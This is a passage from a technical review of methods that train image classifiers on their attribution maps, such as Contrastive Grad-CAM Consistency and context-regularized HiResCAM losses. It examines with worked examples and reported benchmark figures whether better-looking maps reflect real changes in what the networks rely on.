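Outlines are expensive, and people may not know which region a network should use. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, instead required that flipping, shifting or enlarging an image should do the same to its map. Their method is called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). Let g(x) be the Grad-CAM map of image x, Tᵢ a random transformation chosen for image i, and s the cosine similarity of two maps. The extra loss for image i is

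Lᵢ = −log [ exp( s(Tᵢg(xᵢ), g(Tᵢxᵢ)) / τ ) ÷ Σⱼ exp( s(Tᵢg(xᵢ), g(Tⱼxⱼ)) / τ ) ],

where the sum runs over all the images in the batch and τ is 0.5. Suppose a batch has two images, and the transformed map of the first has a similarity of 0.9 with the map of its own transformed image and 0.3 with the other image's map. The loss is then 0.26. It falls as the two maps of the same image become more alike and the maps of different images less so.

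The comparison with other images prevents the trivial solution of an evenly bright map, which stays the same under any flip or shift. When Pillai and colleagues left the other images out, the maps spread across the whole picture.

This loss doesn't refer to objects, so a network that relies on a watermark could satisfy it with a map that follows the watermark. In practice, the maps moved towards objects. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of the map inside the object's box rose from 54.8% to 71.8%, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. On smaller datasets of similar-looking classes, accuracy improved, for example from 83.7% to 85.7% for aircraft types, averaged over three runs. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that vision transformers similarly lost a little accuracy, while their maps became much more stable when the image was flipped.

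Pillai and colleagues also tested both ImageNet networks on photographs of objects in odd situations, such as a person riding a giraffe. The share of the map inside the box rose from 51.7% to 74.2%, but accuracy fell from 40.7% to 38.3%. If CGC had made the network depend less on surroundings, we would expect accuracy on these photographs to rise.

### Changing the map without changing reliance

If a network has not been trained on its attribution maps, a map that highlights the tumour is at least some evidence that the network uses the tumour. Training that rewards such maps makes this evidence weaker, because we would then expect the tumour to be highlighted whether or not the network uses it. Each of the losses above can be reduced by improving the map without changing what the network relies on.

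A gradient penalty can be satisfied by saturation. Let w be the strength of a watermark, which is either 0 or 1 in every training image, and let the watermark add

40 × [ ReLU(w − 0.45) − ReLU(w − 0.55) ]

to the raw score for "horse". This is 0 for any w up to 0.45, climbs steeply, and is 4 for any w from 0.55 upwards. The gradient is 0 at both w = 0 and w = 1, so the penalty is 0 on every training image. But if the rest of the photograph gives a score of −1, the watermark raises the probability of "horse" from 0.27 to 0.95. Ross and colleagues' network evidently did not learn a staircase of this kind for its grey squares, since it would have failed on the random shades.

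Training can change a model's Grad-CAM map without changing the class score, because deep features can move. ResNet-50 averages each feature map before the final layer, so the class score doesn't depend on where in the map a feature appears. Suppose a map has two cells, one over the skull and one over the tumour, and its feature responds to the shape of the skull, with a value of 1 in the skull's cell and 0 in the tumour's. The average is 0.5. Because cells in the last feature maps have large receptive fields, earlier layers can learn to pass the same evidence to the tumour's cell instead. The values become 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5, and Grad-CAM now highlights the tumour. Covering the skull would remove the feature in both cases.

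Setpal and Liu (2026) prove in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that HiResCAM maps can also be changed without changing the model's predictions. A softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same array of numbers to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a patch of grass contributes 3 to "horse" and 1 to "mule", subtracting 3 from both gives 0 and −2. The grass is now dark on the horse map, but it still favours "horse" by 2.

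These constructions show only what is possible, but a result from Pillai and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in training. They also measured their ImageNet networks with an attribution method that CGC does not train on. By that method, the share of the map inside the object's box rose only from 74.8% to 75.5%, compared with the 17-point rise for Grad-CAM. The small gain suggests that most of the change was specific to Grad-CAM, although Pillai and colleagues present it as a sign that the improvement generalizes. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the other method might be insensitive to real changes in the network.

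### CGC on brain scans

Akter and colleagues tested CGC on the brain tumour scans described earlier, a dataset of 3,064 slices from 233 patients in which radiologists outlined the tumours. They trained ResNet-50 with and without the CGC term, using one random seed and five splits of the patients, and kept all of a patient's slices on the same side of each split. They did not use the outlines in training.

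| Average over five splits | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point of the map inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

After CGC, the maps clearly overlapped the tumours more, though the brightest point still fell outside the tumour in almost two-thirds of cases. The region-removal test divides the image into 70 segments and deletes them in order of their average score on the map. The tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localization should not count as better faithfulness, and they don't treat the difference in accuracy as an improvement.

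Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, which may reflect a change in the networks more than in the maps. A network that stays more confident when part of the image is missing has a larger area under both curves, whatever the order of the pixels. For meningioma, one of the tumour types, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion from 0.69 to 0.41, which would fit a network that had become less confident on damaged images. Curves for a random order of pixels would show how much of each change came from the network. The overall changes are also no larger than the spread between splits, which was 0.06 to 0.07.

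Accuracy cannot show whether CGC made the network rely on the tumours, because a network can classify the images in this dataset accurately without using them. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours with high accuracy from images that contained no information about the tumour itself. They suggest that radiologists introduced this bias when choosing which slices to include. A slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour, for instance, also shows the anatomy at that level of the head.

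The published tests remove pixels in the order given by each network's own map, so they don't measure how much either network depends on the tumour. Covering the outlined tumour for both networks would measure this.

### Promoting the wrong regions works too

When map supervision improves accuracy, the choice of regions may not be the reason. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied networks that answer questions about images. These networks often use the question alone and give the answer that was most common for similar questions in training. The study used the VQA-CPv2 benchmark, which penalizes this because the common answers in its test set differ from those in training.

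Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by training the network's gradients to be larger in image regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with other regions. These are the test accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Regions that training promoted | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions people considered relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
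| Regions people considered irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The gain of 8 or 9 points was the same for relevant, irrelevant and random regions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to regularization: the extra term made the network fit its training data less closely, so it relied less on the common answers. Accuracy on the training set did fall, from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On a version of the benchmark where the common answers stay the same between training and testing, both methods reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A much cruder penalty, which pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% on VQA-CPv2 without using any regions.

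Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the usual evaluations are unfair to these methods. The networks receive features that another program has extracted from the image, and those features often lack the information the relevant region should contain, in which case promoting the right region can't help. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this. Their objection limits how far the negative result generalizes, but the original gains still aren't evidence that the networks use the image better.

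An early study of faces has a similar problem with attributing its gains. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, worked with a network that detects lipstick in CelebA photographs. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the eyes and eyebrows as well as the mouth, since people who wear lipstick often wear other makeup. They marked the mouth and trained for one more pass with the added loss

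−ln( area shared by the map's bright part and the mouth ÷ area covered by either ).

They also included altered photographs, some showing only the mouth and others with sunglasses over the eyes. The maps moved to the mouth, and accuracy rose from 92.90% to 93.25%. Adding mouth-only photographs to the ordinary training data without the map loss gave 93.14%, only 0.11 points lower, but that network's maps still highlighted the eyes and eyebrows.

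Accuracy on faces with sunglasses is better evidence. It rose from 83.53% to 86.61%, so hiding the eyes lowered accuracy less than before. But if the extra pass included such faces, the network may just have learned to handle sunglasses.

Yang and colleagues also report gains on faces that have one attribute but lack another that usually accompanies it. On faces with high cheekbones but no smile, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 61.3%. Every face in that set has high cheekbones, so a network that predicts high cheekbones more often will do better on it regardless of which part of the image it relies on. Ruling this out would require testing on smiling faces without high cheekbones.

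### Better accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds

The best recent evidence for training on maps comes from tests that change the background. To close the loophole they found, Setpal and Liu use the difference between two classes' HiResCAM maps, which stays the same when both maps shift together. Their loss also treats the background differently from the object. If a patch of grass favours "horse" over "mule" by 2 in a photograph of a horse, ordinary training counts this as 2 points in the network's favour, while their loss counts it as 2 points against. The network can avoid this penalty only by bringing the background's contribution to zero.

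They compared this method with two older ones that also guide maps, GALS and EBL, and gave every method the same object masks. All the networks were ResNet-50s. In this version of Waterbirds, the background always matches the bird during training. Spawrious contains computer-generated images of dogs, and the breeds appear against new backgrounds at test time. The figures are averages of three runs, except those for ordinary training on ImageNet.

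| Training | Waterbirds, matching scenery | Waterbirds, mismatched scenery | ImageNet | ImageNet objects on new backgrounds | Spawrious, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 41.7% | 82.9% | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| GALS | 97.5% | 54.5% | 82.7% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| EBL | 96.4% | 51.3% | 82.9% | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| Setpal and Liu | 94.4% | 73.3% | 81.9% | 75.8% | 87.5% |

A gain of almost 32 points on mismatched scenery is far larger than the spread of about 4 points between runs, and is hard to explain unless the network relies less on the scenery. The benefit on ImageNet is only about 1 point, with a similar loss on ordinary photographs. GALS and EBL helped on Waterbirds but not on ImageNet or the hard version of Spawrious. Setpal and Liu suggest this is because Waterbirds has only two classes and a single output, where the maps can't shift together.

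The map still overstates the change. On Waterbirds, the background's share of the map fell from 46% to 13%, but mismatched scenery lowered the network's accuracy by 21 points. Setpal and Liu say that a patch whose map values are all zero has no influence on the prediction, but, as with late masking, this is true only of a cell in the last feature maps, and the pixels beneath it can still affect the prediction.

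*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) avoids the need for outlines by training two networks at once, one to predict the label, such as the breed of dog, and the other to predict the background. The loss penalizes similarity between their Grad-CAM maps. On the hard version of Spawrious, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training and 54.4% for GroupDRO, an established method that concentrates training on the worst group.

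The result is less secure than it looks because it depends on how one measures the similarity of two maps. Medina and colleagues tried five measures on this benchmark. Two gave 66.3% and 64.3%, and the other three gave between 38.0% and 54.1%, no better than ordinary training. Even for the best measure, the spread over three runs was 8.7 points.

In its best result on Waterbirds, the method reached 87.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 23.7% for ordinary training. Most of this gain probably came from training on equal numbers of images from each combination of bird and background. GroupDRO with the same balanced sampling reached 86.0% without using maps. In a preliminary comparison using one of the similarity measures, worst-group accuracy on validation images was 85.7% with balanced sampling and 18.1% without it.

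The penalty has its own loophole, because training adjusts both networks. If the breed network relies on snow, training can make the maps differ by shifting the background network's map to the sky. Swapping the backgrounds behind the same dogs would show whether the breed network relies less on the background than it did before.
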